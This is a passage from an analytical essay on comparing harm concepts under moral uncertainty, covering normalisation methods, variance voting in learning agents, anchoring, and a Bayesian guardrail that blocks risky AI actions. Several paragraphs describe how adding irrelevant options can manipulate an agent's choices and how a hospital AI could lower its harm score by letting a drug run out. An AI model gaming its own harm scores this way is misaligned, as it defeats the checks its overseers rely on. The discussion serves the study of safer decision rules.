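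The problem doesn't arise for the medical scores, which lie between 0 and 1, so σ can't exceed 0.5. An agent could also impose a limit, on the grounds that no act can harm more people than exist, but the unit would then depend heavily on the limit. σ is 11 if the agent ignores harms above about a thousand, and 50 if it ignores harms above about a million. Raising the limit therefore makes every ordinary harm count less than a quarter as much, even though hardly any options fall between the two limits. The limit affects MADAM much less, since the distance it equalises rises only from 1.93 to 2.00.

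## Which options the scale is computed over

In the medical example, the six methods measured each concept's spread over the options the doctor had at one moment. This is *narrow* normalisation, in which the agent calculates a new exchange rate for every decision. Under *broad* normalisation, the agent calculates one exchange rate from all the decisions it might face and uses it for each. The two terms come from Sen. Lockhart's proposal was narrow, but *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours a broad version that averages the variance within each possible decision, weighting each decision by its prior probability.

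### Equal stakes and cycles

Narrow normalisation treats every decision as equally important on every concept. With only two options, credence alone settles the choice, as it did for the firefighting robot. An agent with equal credences is then indifferent between no treatment and Treatment 2, and would still be indifferent if Treatment 2's counterfactual score were 0.01 or 0.90 instead of 0.10. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this the more serious of two objections to narrow methods. Whether to tell a lie may matter little to a utilitarian but a great deal to a Kantian, and a narrow scale can't represent that difference.

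Their other objection is that narrow methods produce cycles. They prove it with an example that uses three theories, restated here as three harm concepts.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 (credence 0.4) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Concept 2 (credence 0.3) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Concept 3 (credence 0.3) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the agent can choose only between A and B. Concepts 1 and 3 rate B as less harmful, and their credences add up to 0.7, so it chooses B. Between B and C, it chooses C, which concepts 1 and 2 rate as less harmful, again with a total credence of 0.7. Between C and A, it chooses A, which concepts 2 and 3 rate as less harmful, with a total credence of 0.6. The agent would therefore pay a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. It would then have A again, but would have paid three fees.

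A fixed scale removes the cycle. If the three pairs are equally likely, each concept has the same average variance, so the scores can stay as they are. The expected harms are 1.1 for A, 1.0 for B and 0.9 for C. Only the choice between C and A changes. C is less harmful than A by 2 on concept 1 and more harmful by 1 on each of the others, so after weighting, C wins by 0.8 to 0.6. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat the cycle as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not necessarily a decisive one.

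### The prior that a broad scale needs

A broad scale requires a probability for each decision the agent might face. Suppose a doctor may work in a clinic that stocks only Treatment 1, only Treatment 2, or both. The concepts give the following scores, starting with the score for giving no treatment.

| Drugs in stock | Counterfactual scores | Causal scores |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 only | 0, 0 | 0.30, 0 |
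| Treatment 2 only | 0, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.20 |
| Both | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.46, 0.16, 0.20 |

Treatment 1's causal score falls from 0.16 to 0 when Treatment 2 is out of stock, because everyone who dies on Treatment 1 would then have died whatever the doctor did. We derived this from the original table of patients. The available options can therefore change a harm score itself, before anyone normalises it.

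We also calculated the broad exchange rate under variance normalisation for three priors. The last column gives a threshold for credence in the counterfactual concept. Above that threshold, the doctor withholds Treatment 2 when it is the only drug in stock.

| Prior over clinics | Causal units per counterfactual unit | Withhold Treatment 2 above |
|---|---|---|
| Always Treatment 2 only | 2.0 | 50% |
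| All three equally likely | 3.3 | 38% |
| 90% Treatment 1 only, 5% each for the others | 9.6 | 17% |

The rate rises because every counterfactual score is zero in a clinic that stocks only Treatment 1. The counterfactual concept has no influence there, and broad normalisation compensates by giving it more influence elsewhere. Two doctors with the same credences could therefore treat identical patients differently because one expected to spend more time in a different kind of clinic.

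Few people could say how likely they are to face each possible decision, let alone how every option would score. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues concede that broad methods are much harder to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, and that which rules people should try to follow in practice is a separate question. That is a fair answer for a philosopher, but an AI developer needs a method that can produce a number in practice.

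They also take the probabilities from the agent's fundamental prior, meaning its probabilities before it has learned anything. If it used its current probabilities, the exchange rate would change as it gained experience, and it might have to choose an option knowing that it would afterwards wish it had chosen another. Sepielli had suggested normalising over every conceivable option, which would need no such probabilities. But on many moral views an option's score depends on what else is available, as it does under Treatment 1, so a list of options without the decisions they belong to may not be enough.

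### Variance voting in a learning agent

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied variance normalisation to a reinforcement learning agent. Philosophers usually describe a choice between complete outcomes, but such an agent takes many small actions, each of which affects the decisions it will face later. Its designers therefore have to decide which scores to normalise and over which moments.

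For each moral theory i, the agent learns a value Qᵢ(s, a). This is the total choiceworthiness that the theory assigns, in expectation, to taking action a in situation s and then following the agent's overall policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of those values over the n actions available in s. The theory's variance is

σᵢ² = the average over situations s of (1/n) Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

The agent then takes the action with the highest value of

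Σᵢ Cᵢ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s)) / √(σᵢ² + ε),

where Cᵢ is its credence in the theory and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Ecoffet and Lehman call this *variance voting*. The average covers the situations the agent meets under its own policy, so the scale is broader than a single decision but still depends on how the agent behaves.

Each theory's value for an action should depend on what the agent will do next under its overall policy. In one test, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push a large man in front of a runaway trolley. Q-learning, a standard learning method, values each action as if the best next action will follow, so it sets the utilitarian value of lying too high by including the benefit of the push. At the next step, the deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, outvotes the utilitarian one, and the agent doesn't push. It has lied without saving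 anyone, which is worse than doing nothing on the deontological theory and no better on the utilitarian one. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by training each theory's values on the action the agent actually takes next.

Ecoffet and Lehman compared variance voting with *Nash voting*, which treats each theory as a learning agent with its own goal. Every theory gets the same budget of votes, and at each step it can use some of them for or against any action. The system multiplies the votes by credence and takes the action with the highest total. Because the theories learn to vote against one another, a vote need not reflect how strongly a theory ranks one action above another. They show that Nash voting becomes variance voting if votes must be a rescaled version of a theory's real values and use up budget equal to the square of their size. Their proof assumes that the agent passes through a fixed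 sequence of situations.

### Stakes and compromise on the trolley track

The experiments took place in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In the classic version, a trolley is heading for X people, and the agent can stand on a switch that diverts it towards one bystander. Under the utilitarian theory, diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −X. Under the deontological theory, only harm the agent causes counts, so diverting scores −1 and doing nothing scores 0. In training, X varied between 1 and 10.

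Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence determined the agent's action whatever the value of X, because each theory did best by using all its votes on its preferred action. When an episode contained two trolley problems in a row, with the stakes of the second unknown, the theories learned to save some of their votes, and the agent became somewhat sensitive to the stakes. Under variance voting, the agent was sensitive to the stakes even without a second problem. As X grew, it diverted the trolley at lower credences in utilitarianism.

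That success depends on averaging the variance over many values of X. In a simplified calculation, we treated each episode as one choice between two options and got a utilitarian σ of about 2.6 and a deontological σ of 0.5. When X is 3, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 72%. When X is 10, the threshold falls to 37%. If the agent instead normalised separately for each value of X, the threshold would be 50% whenever X was above 1, just as under Nash voting. The test therefore supports Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' argument for a broad scale.

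A second world adds a middle option.

| | Push the large man | Divert towards 2 people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Nash voting almost never chose to divert the trolley, even when the credences were almost equal. Variance voting chose it whenever the credences were fairly close, and more often as X grew. When X = 5, both theories have the same variance over the three options, so the scores need no rescaling. Diverting then beats doing nothing if the credence in utilitarianism is above 25%, and beats pushing if it is below 75%.

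The lack of compromise comes partly from tactical voting. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the theories without identifying the opponent each one faced, Nash voting sometimes chose the middle option.

These demonstrations use toy worlds with hand-written scores, and each variant had a single training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and for unstable runs Ecoffet and Lehman showed the plot they judged most representative. But the effects of variance voting follow from its formula, so the runs aren't the only evidence for them.

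### The doomsday option

Ecoffet and Lehman showed the main weakness of variance voting in another experiment, where they added a "doomsday" action that harms many people. The scores below are for the case with three people on the track.

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Divert towards 1 person | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −3 | 0 |
| Doomsday | −300 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last by a wide margin, and the agent never chose it. But in many cases, including it as an option changed the agent's choice from diverting the trolley to doing nothing, although it did not affect the choices made under Nash voting.

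We calculated the size of the effect by normalising within a single decision, whereas the paper averages the variance over situations. Without doomsday, σ is 1 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. The gap between diverting and doing nothing is 2 for utilitarianism and 1 for deontology, so dividing by σ makes it 2 for both. Utilitarianism therefore prevails if its credence is above 50%.

With doomsday, σ rises to 140.5 for utilitarianism and 4.5 for deontology. The utilitarian gap shrinks to 2/140.5 = 0.014, while the deontological gap shrinks only to 1/4.5 = 0.222. Utilitarianism now prevails only if the credence in it is above 0.222/(0.222 + 0.014), or 94%. At any credence between 50% and 94%, adding doomsday, an option that nobody would take, changes the outcome from one death to three.

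Choosing another measure of spread doesn't help, because the other five methods all put the new threshold at 93% or 94%. These include range normalisation, which met all of Armstrong's conditions. The worst-case rule has the same problem. If zero means "no harm" and the agent divides by σ, the highest score is 2 for diverting and 3 for doing nothing. Adding the doomsday option changes those scores to 0.222 and 0.021, so the rule switches from diverting to doing nothing, whatever the credences.

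Averaging over values of X, as in the earlier calculation, doesn't help either if doomsday is always available, because the threshold at X = 3 still rises from 72% to 94%. Even if doomsday is available in only one decision in a thousand, the threshold in the other 999 rises to 83%, because squaring gives an extreme score so much influence. A broad scale stops a new option in today's decision from changing today's exchange rate, but the rate still reflects extreme options elsewhere in the prior.

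The 94% figure is defensible if doomsday is about equally bad on both theories. Diverting the trolley is a tenth as bad as doomsday on the deontological scores, whereas two extra deaths are only 1/150 as bad as doomsday on the utilitarian ones, so utilitarianism would then need a very high credence. Normalisation in effect assumes this equality whether or not it is true, because doomsday, once included, accounts for most of the spread on each theory. If the deontological score for doomsday were also −300, the threshold would fall to 33%.

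The obvious repair is to delete any option that every theory ranks below some other option. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that this works in their example, but that the option has to be restored if a third theory favours doomsday, even with a very small credence. They also suggest counting only the actions that the current policy takes, but did not test this. Armstrong notes more generally in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences, and doesn't simply follow one theory, will sometimes let irrelevant options affect the result.

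### When someone controls the options

Whoever supplies an agent's options can exploit this. Suppose that instead of doomsday, someone adds an action that breaks a grave duty but hurts few people, with scores of −10 on utilitarianism and −300 on deontology. Both theories still rank it last, but by our calculation, utilitarianism now prevails at any credence above 1.3%. The threshold can therefore be near 1% or at 94%, depending on which of two useless options is added, while the agent's moral views stay the same. A hospital could cause a similar shift without intending any attack. If it gave an AI system a tool capable of wiping patient records, that could change how the system compared two ordinary treatments, even if the system would never use the tool that way.

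An agent can also change the scale through its behaviour. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a case with two theories, each with a credence of 0.5, that disagree equally strongly about the first move. The move each theory favours leads to a situation in which that theory's scores are more spread out than its rival's. If the agent makes the move the second theory favours, the variances become 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. This gives the first theory's scores slightly more weight, so the agent switches to the other move. The variances then reverse, the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The algorithm converged in their main experiments, and they suggest that a version allowed to choose at random would settle on making each move half the time. A scale based on a fixed prior would also avoid the loop, because it wouldn't change with the agent's behaviour.

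Removing options can lower an action's harm score. Suppose a hospital AI minimises causal harm but scores only its final prescription. It could lower Treatment 1's score from 0.16 to 0 by letting Treatment 2 run out, although the same patients would die on Treatment 1. Scoring complete policies prevents this. Letting Treatment 2 run out and then prescribing Treatment 1 still scores 0.16, because Treatment 2 was available when the policy began.

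Nash voting may have its own weakness here. Ecoffet and Lehman raise, but do not investigate, the possibility that a theory could learn to create high-stakes decisions for its rivals so that they use up their votes.

Sometimes a new option should change the result. *Accounting for Context*, which cites Ecoffet and Lehman's work, describes a self-driving car in a tunnel. It can drive straight on and kill three pedestrians, or swerve into the wall and probably kill its passenger. Suppose people judge that it should swerve. If the tunnel turns out to be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian, then sacrificing the passenger may become more than morality requires. The paper proposes a lower credence in the utilitarian verdict in that case. The third option is a serious alternative that affects what the passenger is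 owed. The doomsday option has no such relevance to the trolley problem, but a normalisation formula can't reflect this difference because it uses only the scores.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) ranks theories by priority, which avoids exchange rates between theories of different rank. It needs a further mechanism for theories of equal rank.

### Narrow scales in language model training

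Developers now use something very close to narrow variance normalisation when they train language models on several rewards at once. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with the usual approach, which applies GRPO to the sum of the rewards. Suppose there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1, and the model writes two responses to a prompt. If one response earns nothing, the other gets a training signal of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both.

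Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately over the responses to one prompt and then add the results. The response that earns both rewards now gets 1.41. A final step divides every total in the training batch by a common number, which keeps the overall size stable without changing how the rewards compare. This method consistently beat GRPO in their tests on software tool use, mathematics and programming. *MO-GRPO*, which also normalises each reward separately, proves that multiplying any one reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it makes no difference, so developers don't have to tune the scales by hand.

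The parallel with rival moral theories is ours, but narrow normalisation has the same weakness here. Suppose the model writes eight responses, and seven earn the same score for harmlessness. Normalisation makes the gap between those seven and the eighth 3.0, as it does for any 7–1 split, whether the eighth scored 0.01 or 100 lower. A trivial lapse then counts as much as a disastrous one against the other rewards. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which response scored higher. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls the method of Liu and colleagues a form of implicit reward weighting. Because the normalisation is narrow, those weights change from prompt to prompt.

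They also change as the model learns, because its own responses set the scale. If it becomes so careful that its responses hardly differ in harm, normalisation will magnify the small differences that remain.

Explicit weights don't always restore control. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy goal even if its weight was low. Giving the reward for the easy goal only when the response had reached a set score on the harder one worked better.

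### Time, ability and attainable policies

An agent might avoid some of these problems by normalising over every policy it could follow from now on. The scale then depends on when the agent computes it. Armstrong gives an example with two utility functions. The first will become either 0 or 1 within a day, and after that nothing can change it by more than 10⁻¹⁰. The second becomes 1 only if a person repeats the same action every day for ten years, and is otherwise 0. Today each has a range of 1, so range normalisation gives them equal weight. In two days the first will have a range of at most 10⁻¹⁰, and normalisation would multiply it by at least ten billion. If the person misses a day, the second function's range falls to 0.

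Armstrong considers this unavoidable for any method based on differences in future expected value, and would therefore normalise only once, at a chosen time. A critic replied that people would almost certainly regret the weights they had fixed, which suggests that something is wrong with the method.

The same critic objected that the scale depends on how powerful the agent is. Someone who values happiness without limit might control an eight-billionth of the universe's resources as an ordinary person, and all of them with the help of a very capable AI. That would multiply the range of their utility function by eight billion. For someone whose utility rises more and more slowly with resources, the range might only double. Gaining power could therefore change the two people's relative weights by a factor of four billion, even though their values stayed the same. Armstrong accepts that the range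 should include the full effect of whatever a person can do.

Researchers who compare learned reward functions also need a scale, and some of them use what an agent can attain. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, measure how far apart two reward functions are. They first remove any differences that don't affect how the functions rank policies in a given environment. They then divide each function by a measure of its size, and finally take the distance between the results. One permitted measure of size is

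max J(π) − min J(π),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π. This is range normalisation over all the policies the agent could follow. It suits their purpose because they want to limit the share of attainable reward that an agent could lose by optimising the wrong function. Losing 1 unit is serious if the best and worst policies differ by 2, and minor if they differ by 1,000. They prove that a small STARC distance guarantees a small worst-case loss measured in this way, and that a large distance guarantees a large one.

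In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.86 with the loss from optimising the wrong function. Two earlier measures each had a correlation of 0.78. One ignores how the environment works, and the other takes it into account but can still be influenced by events that are impossible in that environment.

Skalse and colleagues compare reward functions without adding them together, so their results don't show that this range gives the right weights for averaging. Using it to set those weights would be awkward when an agent gained new abilities, because each harm could then count for less. Suppose a household robot has one reward for tidying and another that subtracts a point for every object it breaks. While it is fixed to a table, it can reach and break at most ten objects, so after range normalisation each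 one is worth a tenth of the scale. If its owners give it wheels and it can break a thousand objects, each one is worth a thousandth. The robot would then give each breakage a hundredth of its previous weight, even though it could break a hundred times as many objects.

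## Setting exchange rates from shared cases, human judgement or probability

Giving the household robot wheels changed its exchange rate because normalisation uses only the scores. An agent can instead use the reasons behind the scores, a method called *anchoring*. If an act is harmful for the same reason under two harm concepts, the agent can set the exchange rate so that the act counts as equally harmful under both, then use that rate in every other case.

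### A death that both concepts count

Suppose someone poisons a healthy person, who dies. The harm is 1 on both concepts, because the poison killed her and she would have stayed alive and well if the poisoner had left her alone. If the counterfactual scores used a unit one-tenth the size, her score would be 10, and the agent would divide every counterfactual score by 10 to put both concepts on the same scale.

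In general, let x be the anchoring act and y a harmless alternative. One unit of counterfactual harm then equals

[h₂(x) − h₂(y)] / [h₁(x) − h₁(y)]

units of causal harm. One such anchor is enough for averaging, but an agent that uses the worst-case rule must also assume that y is equally harmless on both concepts.

The treatment example already contains such an anchor. Treatment 2 kills 10 patients who would have lived untreated, and both concepts count each of them as 1. The exchange rate is therefore one to one, rather than the three that range normalisation gave, and Treatment 2 again ranks above no treatment.

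MacAskill and colleagues add numbers to their case of two utilitarians who disagree only about whether animals count. They suppose that an animal, if it counts, counts half as much as a human. A world with 100 humans is worth 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals raises its value to 500 on the view that counts them and leaves it at 100 on the other. If the only options are these two worlds and an empty one, range normalisation shrinks the scale of the view that counts animals so that 100 humans are worth only 20. Someone who came to believe that animals matter would then have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as before. Giving a human the same value on both views avoids this result.

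The shared case used to set the exchange rate has to be an act that is harmful for the same reason under both concepts. Equal numbers aren't enough, because they don't show equal harm until we know how the two units compare. Someone who thinks that counterfactual harm is narrower and graver could accept the equal numbers and still say that the poisoning is five times as bad if the counterfactual concept is right. The argument for a rate of one is that the poisoning is harmful under both concepts because a person loses a life she would otherwise have had.

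### Average and total wellbeing

Anchoring can give several exchange rates when the concepts agree about several cases. The standard example is again total and average utilitarianism. Philosophers call the two theories' rankings of populations the total view and the average view.

Sepielli once proposed setting the exchange rate between two theories from any three options that both rank in the same order, with the same ratio between the steps. He later abandoned the idea, and Hedden shows in *Does MITE Make Right?* that it leads to a contradiction. Suppose three worlds each contain one person, at wellbeing levels of 10, 4 and 2. On both the average and total views, the gap between the first two worlds is three times the gap between the last two, so the proposal gives each world the same value on both views. If each world instead contains two people at those levels, the ratio is still three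 on both views, so the proposal again requires equal values. But on the scale already fixed, the average view values the worlds at 10, 4 and 2, while the total view values them at 20, 8 and 4.

The size of the anchoring world sets the exchange rate between average and total wellbeing. If everyone in a world of N people gains one unit of wellbeing, the total rises by N and the average by 1. Anchoring on worlds of that size makes one unit of average wellbeing worth N units of total wellbeing.

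Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology*, use an example to show that rescaling one view can reverse a choice between two worlds. One world has 4 people with an average wellbeing of 50, and the other has 16 people with an average of 25. The larger world is better by 200 on the total view and worse by 25 on the average view. If an agent has equal credence in the two views and multiplies the average view's values by N, the choice reverses at N = 8. The agent will choose the larger world if it sets N to the smaller world's population of 4, and the smaller world if it sets N to the larger world's population of 16.

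In Hedden's example, a policy raises the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halves average wellbeing. With an anchor of N people, the agent should reject the policy only if its credence in the average view exceeds 12 billion / (12 billion + N).

| People in the anchoring world | Credence in the average view needed to reject the policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9999999916% |
| 6 billion | 67% |
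| 12 billion | 50% |
| 24 billion | 33% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | practically 0% |

Anchoring on the present population looks reasonable here only because the policy involves populations of a similar size. If the policy instead raised the population to 6 trillion and again halved the average, the threshold with an anchor of 6 billion would be 99.9%.

Greaves and Ord argue that this happens in general. Once the populations at stake are large enough, an agent that maximises expected value will follow the total view or a closely related one, whatever the exchange rate and even if the agent has very low credence in that view. They examine adding one person, accepting a higher risk of extinction to benefit people alive now, and making sacrifices to settle other planets. Their rough estimates suggest that real populations may well be large enough for this to happen. They have some sympathy with readers who would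 take this as a reason to reject expected value. Hedden concludes that any choice of anchor is arbitrary.

Harm concepts can differ in the same way. Suppose one concept counts the number of people a chatbot harms and another counts the share of its users harmed. The developer can expand from 1 million users to 10 million while cutting the share harmed from 0.01% to 0.005%. Each user would be safer, but the number of people harmed would rise from 100 to 500. With equal credence in each concept, the developer should not expand if the concepts are anchored on a service with 1 million users, but should if they are anchored on one with 10 million.

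### One change of mind, two anchors

MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman called Ursula, who at first believes wrongful acts are ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and then comes to think they are equally bad. She might conclude that omissions are worse than she had thought, in which case it might be fitting for her to feel horror at the deaths she has failed to prevent. Or she might conclude that acts are less bad than she had thought, and blame killers less.

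The difference affects what she should do while she is still unsure. For example, her old view might give killing a harm of 10 and letting someone die a harm of 1, and she might have equal credence in the old and new views. If she anchors on killing, both acts have a harm of 10 on the new view. Killing then has an expected harm of 10 and letting someone die has an expected harm of 5.5, so she may kill one person to save two. If she anchors on letting die, both acts have a harm of 1 on the new view. Killing then has an expected harm of 5.5 and letting someone die has an expected harm of 1, so she may kill one person only if doing so saves at least six.

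The counterfactual and causal concepts have a similar disagreement, since only under the causal one is a doctor to blame for deaths that an untried drug would have prevented. MacAskill and colleagues treat the two conclusions open to Ursula as two theories, one an *amplified* version of the other, and allow her to be uncertain between them. If she splits her credence in the new view evenly between these versions, the expected harms are 7.75 and 3.25, and she may kill one person to save three. She no longer has to choose an anchor, but she must decide how plausible each amplified version is. MacAskill and colleagues remark that the problem with comparing theories is having too many ways to do it.

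A third theory can sometimes supply the missing comparison. In another example, Abel is unsure whether only pleasure has value, only accomplishment has value, or both do. He is certain of the exchange rate between them if both have value, so he can use that rate to compare the two narrower theories. Someone unsure whether harm means bodily injury or financial loss could likewise use the rate from a concept that includes both. This doesn't work for Beth, who thinks pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable even if both had value.

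### Ratings of severity and choices under uncertainty

Developers could ask people to rate how bad various acts are, for instance from 0 to 100, as researchers have done with the deceptive dialogues in the next section. That gives a common scale of severity, but each rater has to use some idea of harm. A high rating for the drone strike on the refugee camp may show only that the rater doesn't apply the but-for test. We still wouldn't know how bad the strike would be if the counterfactual concept were right.

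It is better to ask for a rating on the assumption that a particular concept is right. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi, 2022) works through an imagined conversation of this kind. Inti wants to eat a fish but has conflicting intuitions about animal suffering. She first assumes that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns. On a scale where a morally neutral act is 0 and eating the fish is 1, she rates avoiding it at −1 because of her frustrated craving. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering and keeps the same unit. Her frustration is no worse than before, so avoiding the fish is still −1, but eating it is now −6. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, the expected value is −2.5 for eating the fish and −1 for avoiding it, so she decides not to eat it.

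The method works for Inti because she constructs both hypotheses herself and uses the same unit for both. A panel would have to do the same, but its members may not all mean the same thing by a score of 70 out of 100. MacAskill and colleagues suggest comparing how strongly two conscientious people prefer to avoid an act when each fully accepts a different theory. This requires comparing strength of preference between people, and economists dispute whether that can be done.

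Sepielli has also suggested using blame to compare theories. If two theories recommend similar blame for an act, one might assume that the act is similarly wrong under both. Hedden replies that theories can differ about blame for other reasons. One theory might imply that nobody deserves blame because nobody has free will, and a consequentialist theory might recommend blame only where blaming people does some good.

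The other approach infers the rate from what people would choose while still uncertain. In an example Hedden quotes from Jacob Ross, saying that choosing a veal cutlet over a veggie wrap matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality partly means that one should order the wrap if one's credence in Singer's theory exceeds 1%.

The same reasoning gives a rate for the two treatments. Suppose a hospital's ethics board says it would stop giving Treatment 2 if its credence in the counterfactual concept rose above p. At that credence the expected harms are equal, so 0.10kp = 0.20(1 − p), which gives

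k = 2(1 − p)/p.

If p is two-thirds, k is 1, and if p is 25%, k is 6. A second question can check the board's answer. If every patient allergic to Treatment 2 were also robust, the gap between the options would be 0.20 on the counterfactual concept and 0.30 on the causal one. A board with k = 6 should switch at 20% in that case. If it names 40% instead, no single exchange rate fits both of its answers.

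Stefan Riedener has proved that if someone's judgements about such cases and each theory's rankings satisfy certain axioms of decision theory, then some choice of scales makes those judgements match expected value. Hedden finds this unsatisfying because the theorem takes as input the judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty that people wanted the theory to provide. It can still make those judgements consistent, as expected utility theory does for ordinary preferences. But people have plenty of ordinary preferences before they study decision theory, whereas Hedden has few intuitions about what a morally uncertain person should do.

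The objection is less serious if an ethics board finds some cases easier to judge than others. The board can judge the easy cases, set the exchange rate from those judgements, and use it to decide the rest. If the board has no view about any of the cases, it can't use the formula to set a rate.

### Willingness to pay and certainty equivalents

Stuart Armstrong's post *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* describes most of the earlier normalisations as games. Dividing each player's utility by the amount they would give up to change one outcome into another puts the players on a common scale. In range normalisation, this is the amount a player would give up to take control from a nemesis who would make the worst possible choices, and in max-mean, it is the amount they would give up to replace random choices with their own. Variance normalisation can't be described this way because it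 depends on squares of utilities.

With both treatments available, someone who accepted the counterfactual concept would give up 0.10 to move from the worst option to the best, and someone who accepted the causal concept would give up 0.30. The exchange rate is still three because each amount is in the units of that person's own concept. When a reader of the post asked what it means to "pay" utility, another replied that it means accepting something bad outside the game to get a better result within it, and that people often express the price in dollars. Only a price in something both people value would anchor the exchange rate.

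Armstrong also includes a game in which each player pays to move from a default option to full control. If the default is Treatment 2, someone who accepts the counterfactual concept pays 0.10 and someone who accepts the causal concept pays 0.04, so the exchange rate is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. If the default is no treatment, the person who accepts the counterfactual concept pays nothing, because no treatment is already one of their best options, and the method would have to divide by zero.

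Economists already have a rule that converts each utility function into money before comparing them. In *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015), Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva wanted to explain why people often favour a certain gain over a gamble more strongly than standard theory allows. They describe a person who evaluates a gamble with a whole set of utility functions. For each function v, the person finds the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sum of money that would be exactly as good as the gamble. The value of the gamble is the lowest of these sums:

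V(p) = the minimum over v of v⁻¹(E_p[v]).

Suppose the two functions are v(x) = x and v(x) = √x, and a gamble pays $100 or nothing with equal probability. Its expected utility is 50 on the first function, equivalent to $50, and 5 on the second, equivalent to $25. The gamble's value is the lower amount, $25, so the person would prefer $30 for certain.

When utilities are converted to money, multiplying the second function by 100 doesn't change the choice, because 500 units on the new scale still correspond to $25. Under the ordinary worst-case rule, the same change reverses the choice. The lowest utilities are 5 for the gamble and 5.5 for the $30 before the change, and 50 and 30 after it. Converting to money therefore gives a worst-case rule that is unaffected by separate changes to each function's unit and zero point.

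An agent could convert harm scores in the same way, into the number of clear killings that would be equally bad. Treatment 2 is then equivalent to 10 killings per hundred patients on one concept and 20 on the other, while no treatment is equivalent to 0 and 40. The agent therefore chooses Treatment 2 over no treatment, whatever units the concepts originally used.

Every function in the set must increase with the yardstick, so harms can't be converted into money under a concept that gives money no weight. The choice of yardstick also affects how much influence each concept has. Suppose two concepts give a death a harm of 1, but losing $1 million has a harm of 0.1 on the first and 0.01 on the second. If the agent measures harm in deaths, a death counts equally on both. If it measures harm in money, a death counts as much as losing $10 million on the first and $100 million on the second, so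 the concept that gives money less weight has more influence over decisions about life and death.

### The probability of a harmful event

Probabilities look like a common scale, since 10% means the same thing whichever hypothesis it comes from. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. It mentions Richens's and Beckers's definitions but adopts neither. Its aim is a *guardrail*, a check that blocks an AI's proposed action if the probability of harm might be too high.

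The guardrail considers many theories of how the world works, each with a posterior (its probability given the data so far). Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Acting on the highest probability of harm that any theory gives would be safe but extremely cautious, so the researchers adjust for how plausible each theory is. The invented figures below illustrate this adjustment.

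| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 5% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% |
| 4 | 3% | 90% |

The weighted average is 6.2%. One of their methods multiplies the two columns, finds the theory with the largest product and takes that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. Here the fourth theory has the largest product, so the estimate is 90%. They prove that with enough independent data from a fixed source, this estimate is never below the true probability.

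Another method doesn't need independent data. It ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps. With α = 0.1 it keeps the first two and gives 5%, with α = 0.05 it keeps three and gives 20%, and with α = 0.02 it keeps all four and gives 90%. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate is never too low.

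The test of the guardrails used an agent that repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown rewards. Any reward above a threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a small α made the guardrail reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, the guardrail seldom intervened and the agent often died. Intermediate values of α did about as well as the simple weighted average. The agent knew which event counted as harm, so the test covered only uncertainty about the facts.

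Bengio and colleagues also allow the theories to include different interpretations of harm. The scores for the two treatments fit this approach because, with utilities of 0 and 1, they are already probabilities that a patient will suffer a harmful death. Treatment 2 has a probability of 10% on the counterfactual concept and 20% on the causal one, compared with 0% and 40% for no treatment. A guardrail that uses the higher figure and blocks anything above 25% allows Treatment 2 and blocks no treatment. With a limit of 15%, it blocks both. In the experiment, the episode ended when the guardrail rejected every action, but a doctor must still choose one of the two options.

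The guarantees are weaker for definitions than for facts. A true theory gains probability by predicting the data better than its rivals, but the counterfactual and causal concepts of harm make the same predictions about who lives and dies. Bengio and colleagues discuss a similar pair of hypotheses, "harm has occurred" and "harm is recorded as having occurred". As long as the recording works, no observation changes their relative probability. A low α keeps both in the set, so the guardrail can protect against either, but it can't determine which is right. Labelled examples of harm might distinguish between two definitions. The approach needs a source of such information, but the paper leaves this to future work.

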